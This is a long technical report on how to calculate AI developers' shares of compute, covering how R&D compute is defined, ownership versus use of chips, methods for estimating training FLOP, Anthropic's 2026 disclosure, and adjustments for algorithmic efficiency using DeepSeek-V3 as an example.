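Research needs labor to produce ideas and compute to test them. Labor here includes work done by AI. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive, and that accounting for this growth in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

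Tadepalli says that this conclusion does not depend on the exact equation, but the relationship between a developer's share of compute and its share of progress does. Suppose two developers have equal labor and one has three times the R&D compute. By this formula, that developer progresses 1.64 times as fast, so it makes 62% of their combined progress with 75% of the compute. If it also has three times the labor, it progresses three times as fast, because the exponents add up to 1, and its share of progress is also 75%. The second case may become more common as AI takes over more of the research, since AI labor runs on chips.

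### Deciding which research advances capabilities

R&D compute also includes compute used for safety research, and it seems perverse to assign a developer more of the risk for research meant to reduce it. Excluding that compute requires a definition of safety research and someone to check how developers apply it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of the company's R&D compute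 and research driven by AI took about 12%.

A week is a short sample, and the percentages can't be used to calculate a compute share without a total. But they suggest how much it matters whether safety work is counted. Suppose two developers have equal R&D compute, and one uses 6% of it for safety while the other uses none. Leaving out the safety work changes their shares from 50% each to 48.5% and 51.5%, a difference small enough for an analyst to ignore.

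The boundary matters more when a lot of work falls close to it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a detailed method for drawing it. The paper proposes that developers slow AI progress by moving compute away from capabilities research, and outsiders would need to verify that a company had done so. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours used and the person or account responsible. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

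Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities towards the capabilities total, even if it also improves safety. In their example, an invented company puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research and 4% into other research. Another 19% serves customers, 4% runs filters against misuse, and 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but their exchanges with the model later become training data, so it counts towards capabilities, for a total of 66%.

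They don't think this basic scheme would withstand a company determined to cheat, which might, for instance, run experiments on chips outside the scheme or label capabilities research as something else. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. That would be accurate enough for a compute share. If two developers had equal compute and one were measured 6% too low and the other 6% too high, their shares would be 47% and 53%.

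Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set two conditions for a definition. Capping the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to get around the cap, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job. The simplest definition that meets both conditions covers everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and for serving the public. They don't expect any definition to identify exactly which work improves capabilities, so they would rather include harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

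That preference makes sense for a cap, but it can distort a share. Suppose two developers each put 70 units of compute into work that plainly advances capabilities, and one of them puts another 20 into safety research that might also advance them. Counting the doubtful work raises that developer's share from 50% to 56%, so doing more safety research makes it appear to contribute more to the risk. It is better to calculate a share both with and without the doubtful work.

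### Whose compute goes in the total

The denominator could be the compute of the frontier developers, of all AI developers, or of every AI chip in the world. Changing it raises or lowers every developer's share by the same factor. For example, OpenAI used about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so its share is about 1.5 times as large with any of these denominators.

Epoch AI's September 2026 data cover five frontier developers. Its median estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents, are 1.74 for OpenAI, 1.58 for Google DeepMind, 1.19 for Anthropic, 1.00 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. They add up to 6.13 million.

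Epoch AI estimated in May that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million would have been in operation if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. On that basis, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the compute in operation at roughly 10–15%. The September median estimate for OpenAI gives a similar share, 11–15%, but Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Combining the extremes of that interval with those of the 12–16 million range gives a share between 8% and 18%.

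| Share at the end of 2025 | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used, out of the five developers' total | 28% | 26% | 19% | 16% |
| Chips used, out of all in operation | 11–15% | 10–13% | 7–10% | 6–8% |
| Chips used, out of all sold | 9% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Chips owned, out of all sold | very few | about 25% | very few | about 10% |

The first three rows count only the chips that Google's and Meta's AI labs used, and the last counts everything their parent companies owned.

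In May, Epoch AI thought the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September medians for their share of the chips in operation were 38–51%. The rest run smaller developers' models, open models, and systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements. Dividing by all chips therefore lowers each frontier developer's share partly because other companies use many chips for advertising, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

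Limiting the total to frontier developers avoids this, but requires deciding which developers count. Epoch AI chose five companies that probably have the most compute, and notes that they don't necessarily have the best models. None of them is Chinese, so any share calculated from this group implicitly treats Chinese developers' contribution as zero. Epoch AI also says it knows little about Amazon's and Microsoft's own frontier work.

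The total for all developers would be the fairest denominator in principle, but Epoch AI does not provide one. If the developers outside the five used another 1 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI's share would be 24%, and if they used 2 million, it would be 21%. Both figures are much closer to its share of the five developers' total than to its share of all chips. When the other developers' figures can't be found, a rough estimate is usually better than leaving those developers out.

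### Owning chips and using them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of these hyperscalers rent chips to other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. If compute were counted by ownership, OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no share and Oracle would have a large one.

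Ownership also overstates what an AI lab inside a larger company can use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by far the most of any company. It says that about half its AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and some of the rest runs products unrelated to frontier AI. Google DeepMind used only about 1.6 million. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and its AI lab used about 1 million. Epoch AI is unsure of the figures for both labs because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips.

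Renting can also shift compute from one developer to another while the chips' owner stays the same. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. On the end-of-2025 figures, that would raise Anthropic's share among the five developers from 19% to 24% and cut SpaceXAI's from 10% to 5%.

A compute share meant to reflect risk should count chips under the company that uses them, because that company decides what to train on them. Ownership data are still useful as a check. Owners know how many chips each customer rents and can refuse to rent more. But an analyst who mixes ownership and use data can count the same chip twice, once for the cloud company that owns it and once for the developer that rents it. Epoch AI avoids this by leaving the chips that Google rents to Anthropic out of Google DeepMind's total.

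### A single year or a running total

The figures above count the chips available on one day, whereas a compute share is usually defined by the operations performed over a period. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 41% of the chips held by Anthropic and OpenAI combined at the end of 2025. Over the whole year, Anthropic accounted for 29% of the two companies' combined spending on cloud computing ($6.8 billion against OpenAI's $16.3 billion). Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or that the figures may rest on different accounting. If late growth is the main reason, a year-end count overstates how much computing Anthropic did during the year.

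A cumulative total includes the compute used for old models, which matters because they can stay in use and a developer can't take back weights it has released. In practice, though, a developer's early years add little to the total. If its compute grows by a factor of g every year, the latest year accounts for 1 − 1/g of everything it has ever used, which is 67% when compute triples each year and 75% when it quadruples. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You, roughly as much as its reported compute spending for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

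So the two methods give similar answers when every developer's compute is growing fast. Suppose two developers used the same compute this year, but one has been quadrupling its compute every year and the other tripling it. The faster-growing one has 50% of this year's total and 47% of the cumulative total.

Annual and cumulative counts give different results when a developer stops training models. Suppose a company did half of all the training in a field where compute quadruples every year, and then quit. A year later, its share is zero by the annual count and 12.5% by the cumulative count. The cumulative figure makes more sense if the company published its models' weights, and the annual figure if it shut the models down. For companies that are still training, the annual count is simpler and closer to the current frontier, although checking the previous year will show whether one large run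 has distorted the result.

### Four invented developers

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, train all of one year's frontier models. Their largest runs take 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which add up to 10²⁷. If we count only those runs, A has 50% of the compute, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%. This base case assumes that the figures are exact and the developers are equally efficient. R&D compute would be the better measure, but developers rarely disclose how they divide it up, so the base case uses largest runs.

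The table below changes one choice at a time:

| What the share counts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs (base case) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| All released models, if D released six the size of its largest and the others one each | 40% | 24% | 12% | 24% |
| All R&D compute, if the largest run is a tenth of B's R&D and a fifth of everyone else's | 38% | 46% | 12% | 4% |
| Largest runs, with smaller developers adding 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the total | 40% | 24% | 12% | 4% |
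| Largest runs over two years, if A trained nothing the year before and the others half as much | 40% | 36% | 18% | 6% |

The difference between B and the others in the R&D row is about the same as the one Denain and Wu found between OpenAI and MiniMax, and it puts B ahead of A. Counting all released models moves D from last place to level with B. Adding the smaller developers or the earlier year changes the percentages but not the order of the four. The choice of numerator therefore needs the most care when ranking developers, but dividing a bill among them also requires the right denominator and period.

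## Estimating a developer's compute from outside

The exact figures for the four developers were invented. Real frontier developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so an analyst has to estimate it from other information, such as a model's size, its test scores, or the chips its developer had. Two methods can agree to within about 15% for an openly documented model, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more for many of the models that matter most.

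### Parameters and training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods behind the group's public database of AI models. When a developer hasn't reported training compute, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations with the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats if the developer trained on the data more than once.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. Processing a token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP.

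Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published nearly everything about it. The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives the same figure.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and 50 billion are active, using the full trillion would make the estimate 20 times too high. The formula can also overestimate compute for small models. For the 2017 model from *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer design, it gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer calculation gives about 7 × 10¹⁸. The estimates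 differ because nearly 30% of that model's parameters are in tables used to look up words, which takes no arithmetic. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, those tables hold only a tiny fraction of the parameters.

The more serious limitation is that the formula requires two numbers that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't usually publish for their best models.

### Chips and time

The second method starts from the hardware:

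C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time for Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 78 days on the 16,384 chips it used. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the format Meta used. At that speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta put utilization in the main phase of pretraining at about 40%, which gives an estimate of 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% above the figure from the formula. The two figures would match if utilization averaged about 35%. Some of the hours may have been spent on restarts or on stages of training that used the chips less efficiently.

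Without Meta's utilization figure, an analyst would have had to assume one. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs, which gives an estimate of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

Two other mistakes would cause larger errors. Meta's total for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 was 39.3 million hours, and using that for the largest model alone would add 27% to the estimate. Assuming that the chips worked on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, would double it. Developers often don't disclose the number format, which has become harder to guess as newer chips favor 8-bit and smaller formats.

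The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute also accepts a hardware method for a first assessment, but describes it as chip-days multiplied by peak speed and doesn't mention utilization. This method gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, which would put the model over California's threshold. An overestimate is harmless when the purpose is to find models that deserve a closer look. In a compute share, though, a developer measured at peak speed would appear to have done more than twice as much training as a rival that did the same amount but was measured at 40% utilization.

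When the number of chips is secret, an analyst can estimate compute from electrical power. The LessWrong discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* includes such an estimate for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model called Spud. Each company had an estimated 1–2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025. If 300 megawatts of that went to one training run, it would have powered about 200,000 H100s. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization, three months of training comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The arithmetic is sound, but the size of the allocation, the length of the run and the number format are guesses, and an error in any of them causes a proportional error in the result.

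### Cost

A developer that won't disclose its compute may still say roughly what a model cost. Solving Denain and Wu's cost formula for compute then gives an estimate. If H100s cost $2 an hour and run at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, $30 million pays for 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million.

Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at $70 million, half as much. At that price, the same $30 million would buy 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The right price depends on whether a developer owns its chips, rents them at a discount or uses another company's designs. The estimate also depends on what the quoted cost covers. If it includes salaries or failed experiments, the method overstates the final run's compute, and if it leaves out post-training, the method understates total compute.

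Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large, a French model, from its reported training cost and the prices of the cloud company Scaleway. The estimate was 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so close to the EU's threshold that a 10% change in the assumed price could move the model to the other side.

### Benchmark scores

If nothing is known about a model's hardware or cost, its benchmark scores can serve as evidence of its training compute. For each available benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which the curve matches the unknown model's score, and takes the median of the estimates from all the benchmarks.

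The method assumes that the unknown model's developer gets about as much capability from its compute as the reference models' developers get from theirs. A small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in compute. On a curve with the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, a model that scores 60% appears to have been trained with 3.3 times as much compute as one that scores 50%. If the higher score came entirely from better data, the compute estimate would be 3.3 times the true figure.

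Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. To test the method, it removed each model with known compute from the data in turn and estimated its compute from the remaining models (*Models over 1e25 FLOP*). The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. An overestimate like this is expected when a developer trains unusually efficiently.

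Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend partly on the compute used for that reasoning. It also chose not to use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the reference models and probably benefited from better training techniques. So the method stopped working for many frontier models in about 2025, when developers were also becoming more secretive.

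These estimates can also lead to circular reasoning. Epoch AI derived them from benchmark performance, so it warns against using them to study how compute relates to benchmark performance. A compute share intended as evidence about risk has the same problem if an analyst infers every developer's compute from test scores, because the share is then a comparison of test scores.

### Price and speed of service

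The price a developer charges for using a model gives some information about the model's size, because a larger model costs more to run. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. If a developer charges $5 per million input tokens and 80% of that is gross margin, $1 is left for chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for half an hour on one H100. If the chip works on 8-bit numbers at 60% utilization, it performs 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, enough to process the million tokens with a model of about 1.1 trillion active parameters.

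Getting from size to training compute takes another assumption, the number of training tokens per parameter. Call this ratio r. Then D = r × N, and the formula becomes

C = 6 × r × N²

Llama 3.1 405B had a ratio of about 39. With a ratio of 60, the invented model would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But if the margin were 90% instead of 80%, the chips would cost 50 cents, the model would be half the size, and its training compute would be a quarter as large, about 10²⁶. Few outsiders know a developer's margin that precisely. (The example also ignores output tokens, which cost more to produce and complicate the calculation.)

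The speed at which a model generates text puts a separate limit on its size. Each time the model generates a token, the chips must read its parameters from memory. A group of chips that can read 100 terabytes a second and produces 50 tokens a second for each user can read at most 2 terabytes per token. The model can therefore have at most about 2 trillion parameters if each takes up one byte. The limit is higher if the system generates several tokens each time it reads the memory, as many now do. The limit also applies to the total number of parameters, while training compute depends on the active ones, so an analyst must also guess what fraction is active.

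### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three grades, each corresponding to a 90% interval:

| Grade | The true value should be within a factor of | Range for an estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

An estimate counts as "confident" if the developer reported the figure or if the only real unknown is something like utilization, which varies within a narrow range. Further gaps, such as an unknown number format, can lower the grade to "likely". Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time are usually "speculative". The grade reflects the least certain of an entry's values for compute, parameters and data, so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests, as it is for Llama 3.1 405B.

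*Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models, the latest from mid-2025, and uses slightly different labels. Nine have high-precision estimates, 14 have low-precision ones and ten are speculative. For eight of the speculative ones, Epoch AI gives no figure, only its reasons for thinking they exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. It found another 22 models that might be above that threshold but probably aren't.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, including all ten with speculative compute estimates. The nine high-precision estimates are all for models from other companies, such as Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which published more about their models or their hardware. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There may have been a larger run at a company that published nothing about it.

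### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet correction

Anthropic has twice said publicly that outsiders overestimated its training compute. The first time was in early 2025, after an article described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Anthropic told the writer that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. Willison (2025) reproduced the correction in March.

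The cost method would have caught this mistake. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $140 million on the assumptions above, or $70 million on Heim and Koessler's, both more than "a few tens of millions". Epoch AI's entry for the model is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. But Epoch AI based that entry on Anthropic's comments about cost, so its agreement with those comments doesn't test Epoch AI's methods.

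The entry for the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is better evidence. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from benchmark scores, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two figures are consistent, though both are too rough for a close check.

### The December 2026 disclosure

The second correction came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic stated that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many had taken considerably less and that public estimates were typically too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, Kaplan also thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, because algorithms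 are improving so fast.

Epoch AI's list has five Claude models, all from before 2026:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Grade | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Comments about cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | Scaling up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
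| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Scaling up, and comparison with rivals |

The disclosure doesn't directly contradict any of these estimates, four of which are below 10²⁶ FLOP, but it makes the figure for Opus 4 look high. Epoch AI assumed that a larger and newer model had taken much more compute, perhaps as much as GPT-4.5 or Grok 3. If most of Anthropic's models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP a year later, that assumption is weaker than it seemed. Epoch AI's notes on Opus 4 give a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the lower half fits the disclosure well. The gap may be even larger than this comparison suggests, because Anthropic's figure includes post-training, whereas Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately from its main figure.

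Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had published a higher estimate. Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 series, whose later versions came out in 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. After the disclosure, in a reply to backslashN, Nesov revised several of the assumptions behind that figure:

| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
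| Utilization when serving users | 0.6–0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Chips (H100 equivalents) | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute from 6 × r × N² | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The last row applies the formula to Nesov's figures. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute. The smaller model accounts for the other factor of about two, since compute depends on the square of N. The model is smaller because utilization is lower. A given price and margin limit the chip time available per token, and at lower utilization the chips process fewer parameters in that time. Cutting utilization from 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce 650 billion parameters to about 430 billion, close to Nesov's new figure.

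The estimate depends on the number format because an H100 performs half as many operations per second in 16-bit as in 8-bit. Chips that would have performed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit, 50,000 of them in this case, would perform only 1.5 × 10²⁶ in 16-bit. That is still too many, so Nesov also halved the number of chips.

The original assumptions were all reasonable, but if the new guess is right, their combined error was a factor of about four. There is no way to confirm the new guess. Nesov chose its values to keep the estimate below 10²⁶ FLOP, and other combinations would do the same. For example, a model with 650 billion active parameters and 39 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Llama 3.1 405B, would have taken 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov similarly cut a forecast for Anthropic's next large model, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit to 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit.

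### Missing totals and missing rules

Anthropic gave no figure for any individual model and no total for the year. Calculating its compute share requires the total, which is hard to estimate from a statement about "most" models. Suppose a developer released seven models that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each to train and three that took 5 × 10²⁶ each. Most of its models would be below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the three large ones would account for 81% of its training compute. Nesov thinks something similar may be true of Anthropic, whose largest models are Mythos and the Fable series.

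The disclosure also didn't include an accounting method, apart from the clarification about post-training. The Frontier Model Forum's brief shows how much a method would have to specify. It recommends counting operations equally whatever the number format. It also recommends leaving out discarded versions of the model and operations repeated only to save memory, and allowing approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

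Even those rules don't mention synthetic data or distillation, which Epoch AI says often go uncounted. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its output to train a small one with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The small model is below 10²⁶ FLOP if only its own training counts, but far above it if the large model's training counts too. Anthropic hasn't said how it would treat such a case, or whether any of its 2026 models were made this way.

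Other developers disclose even less. McCandlish said that publishing these figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data. If so, outsiders who infer compute from capability will overestimate Anthropic's compute by more than its competitors', which would inflate their estimate of its compute share.

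### From errors in compute to errors in share

In the four-developer example, A used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other three used 5 × 10²⁶ between them, so A's share was 50%. Now suppose that these figures are outside estimates and that each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, as in Epoch AI's best grade. At one extreme, A really used a third as much as estimated and everyone else used three times as much:

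1.67 / (1.67 + 15) = 10%

At the other extreme, A used three times its estimate and the others used a third of theirs, so A's share is 15 / (15 + 1.67) = 90%. In general, if estimates can be wrong by a factor of f, the ratio of A's compute to everyone else's can be wrong by a factor of f². With f = 10, A's share could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

A's share would reach these limits only if all four errors were as large as possible and A's went the opposite way from the other three, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. If a factor of three is treated as a 90% interval and errors are assumed to be symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, A's share has a 90% interval of roughly 19% to 77%. Errors in the figures for B, C and D partly cancel when the figures are added, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the error in A's figure.

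| Errors in the estimates | A's share |
|---|---|
| All four wrong by the same factor | 50% |
| Only A's wrong, by up to a factor of three | 25–75% |
| Independent errors, each with a 90% interval of a factor of three | about 19–77% |
| A's wrong by a factor of three, the others by three in the opposite direction | 10% or 90% |

An error that scales every developer's estimate by the same factor doesn't affect their shares. If an analyst assumes 40% utilization for everyone and the true figure is 30% for everyone, every estimate is a third too high, but the shares are still correct. Using one method for all developers is therefore better than using the best available method for each. If Meta's figure comes from parameters and tokens while Anthropic's comes from benchmark scores, an error in one method will change the shares.

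Using the same method for every developer doesn't correct an error that affects only one of them. Suppose every estimate is right except B's, which is four times too high, as Nesov's original guess for Opus 4 was if the revised one is correct. If the estimated shares are 50% for A and 30% for B, the true shares are about 65% and 10%. Adding up more of B's models wouldn't fix this. Random errors tend to average out over many models, but McCandlish complained that estimates of Claude's compute are typically too high.

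Rankings are more reliable than percentages when the developers' compute estimates are far enough apart. If the errors are independent and like those in the table, there is about a 29% chance that B used more compute than A, but less than a 1% chance that D did.

A developer's total compute is easier to estimate than the compute used to train its models. Epoch AI estimates it from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates, and its 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is within a factor of about 1.4 of the median. If the estimates for all four invented developers were that accurate, A's share would be between 34% and 66% even in the worst case. But total compute includes the chips that serve customers, and separating those from R&D brings back some of the uncertainty. An outsider can still probably estimate a share of total compute more accurately than a share of final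 training runs, although the law counts only training.

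## Adjusting for differences in algorithmic efficiency

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most tests. Training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for Meta's model, which had come out five months earlier. If only these two runs are counted, DeepSeek's compute share is 8% and Meta's is 92%. These shares correctly measure how much computation each developer used, but they don't reflect that DeepSeek had the better model.

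The usual remedy is to multiply each developer's compute by a factor for its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of training compute.

### Effective compute

Write mᵢ for developer i's efficiency relative to some reference method. The developer's effective compute is then

Eᵢ = mᵢ × Cᵢ

A developer's effective compute is the amount of compute that someone using the reference method would need to match the developer's model. If a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the reference method, the ratio of its effective compute to its actual compute, m, is 6. A developer's adjusted share is its effective compute divided by the group's total effective compute.

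Better algorithms and better data both raise m. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, from either cause, and describes "algorithmic progress" as a slightly misleading name for it.

Cheaper chips lower the cost of training but do not raise m. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train. It offers a guess at the sources of this roughly 600-fold drop in cost: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from better use of the chips, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so nanochat's m relative to GPT-2 would be about 40. An analyst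 who used the cost ratio as m and multiplied it by FLOP would overstate effective compute 15-fold.

### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek's technical paper on the model gives the numbers needed to count its operations. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

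The same formula gives 11.5 times as much for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek put both models through the same tests after pretraining:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 52.8% | 64.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9% | 65.2% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 89.2% | 88.9% |
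| Predicting varied text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |

If the two models were equally capable, DeepSeek's m relative to Meta would be 11.5. Llama was slightly better at text prediction, which makes m a little lower. On MMLU-Pro, however, DeepSeek's model scored 64.4% and Llama scored 52.8%. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found for that exam, this gap is equivalent to a fourfold difference in compute, which would make m about 47. After post-training, DeepSeek's model scored 75.9% and Llama scored 73.3%, and the same calculation gives an m of about 17.

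For one pair of well-documented models, m ranges from about 11 to 47, depending on the test and the stage of training. DeepSeek had raised the proportion of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains part of the spread. Estimating a share of catastrophic risk would require values of m from tests of dangerous abilities, and none of the tests used here was designed to measure those abilities.

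### What each design choice saved

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, along with one that it always uses. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute on the same data. But it would also have been more capable, so 18 overstates the saving. The saving should instead be measured against the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier studies to put the gain from mixtures of experts at about twofold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* would raise this to perhaps threefold for DeepSeek's heavily tuned version.

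The second choice was compressed attention. Attention is the mechanism through which a model uses information from earlier tokens, and it normally requires storing a large record of each one. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for ordinary attention of the same dimensions. The memory saved makes long inputs and outputs cheaper to process when the model is in use, but compression hardly changes the number of operations in training, so it adds little to m.

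DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. This can halve the time and cost of training, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations. DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, almost exactly what Meta achieved with 16-bit numbers on H100s, so even the saving in time is hard to see here. The faster arithmetic probably made up for the slower links and for the extra communication that a mixture of experts requires.

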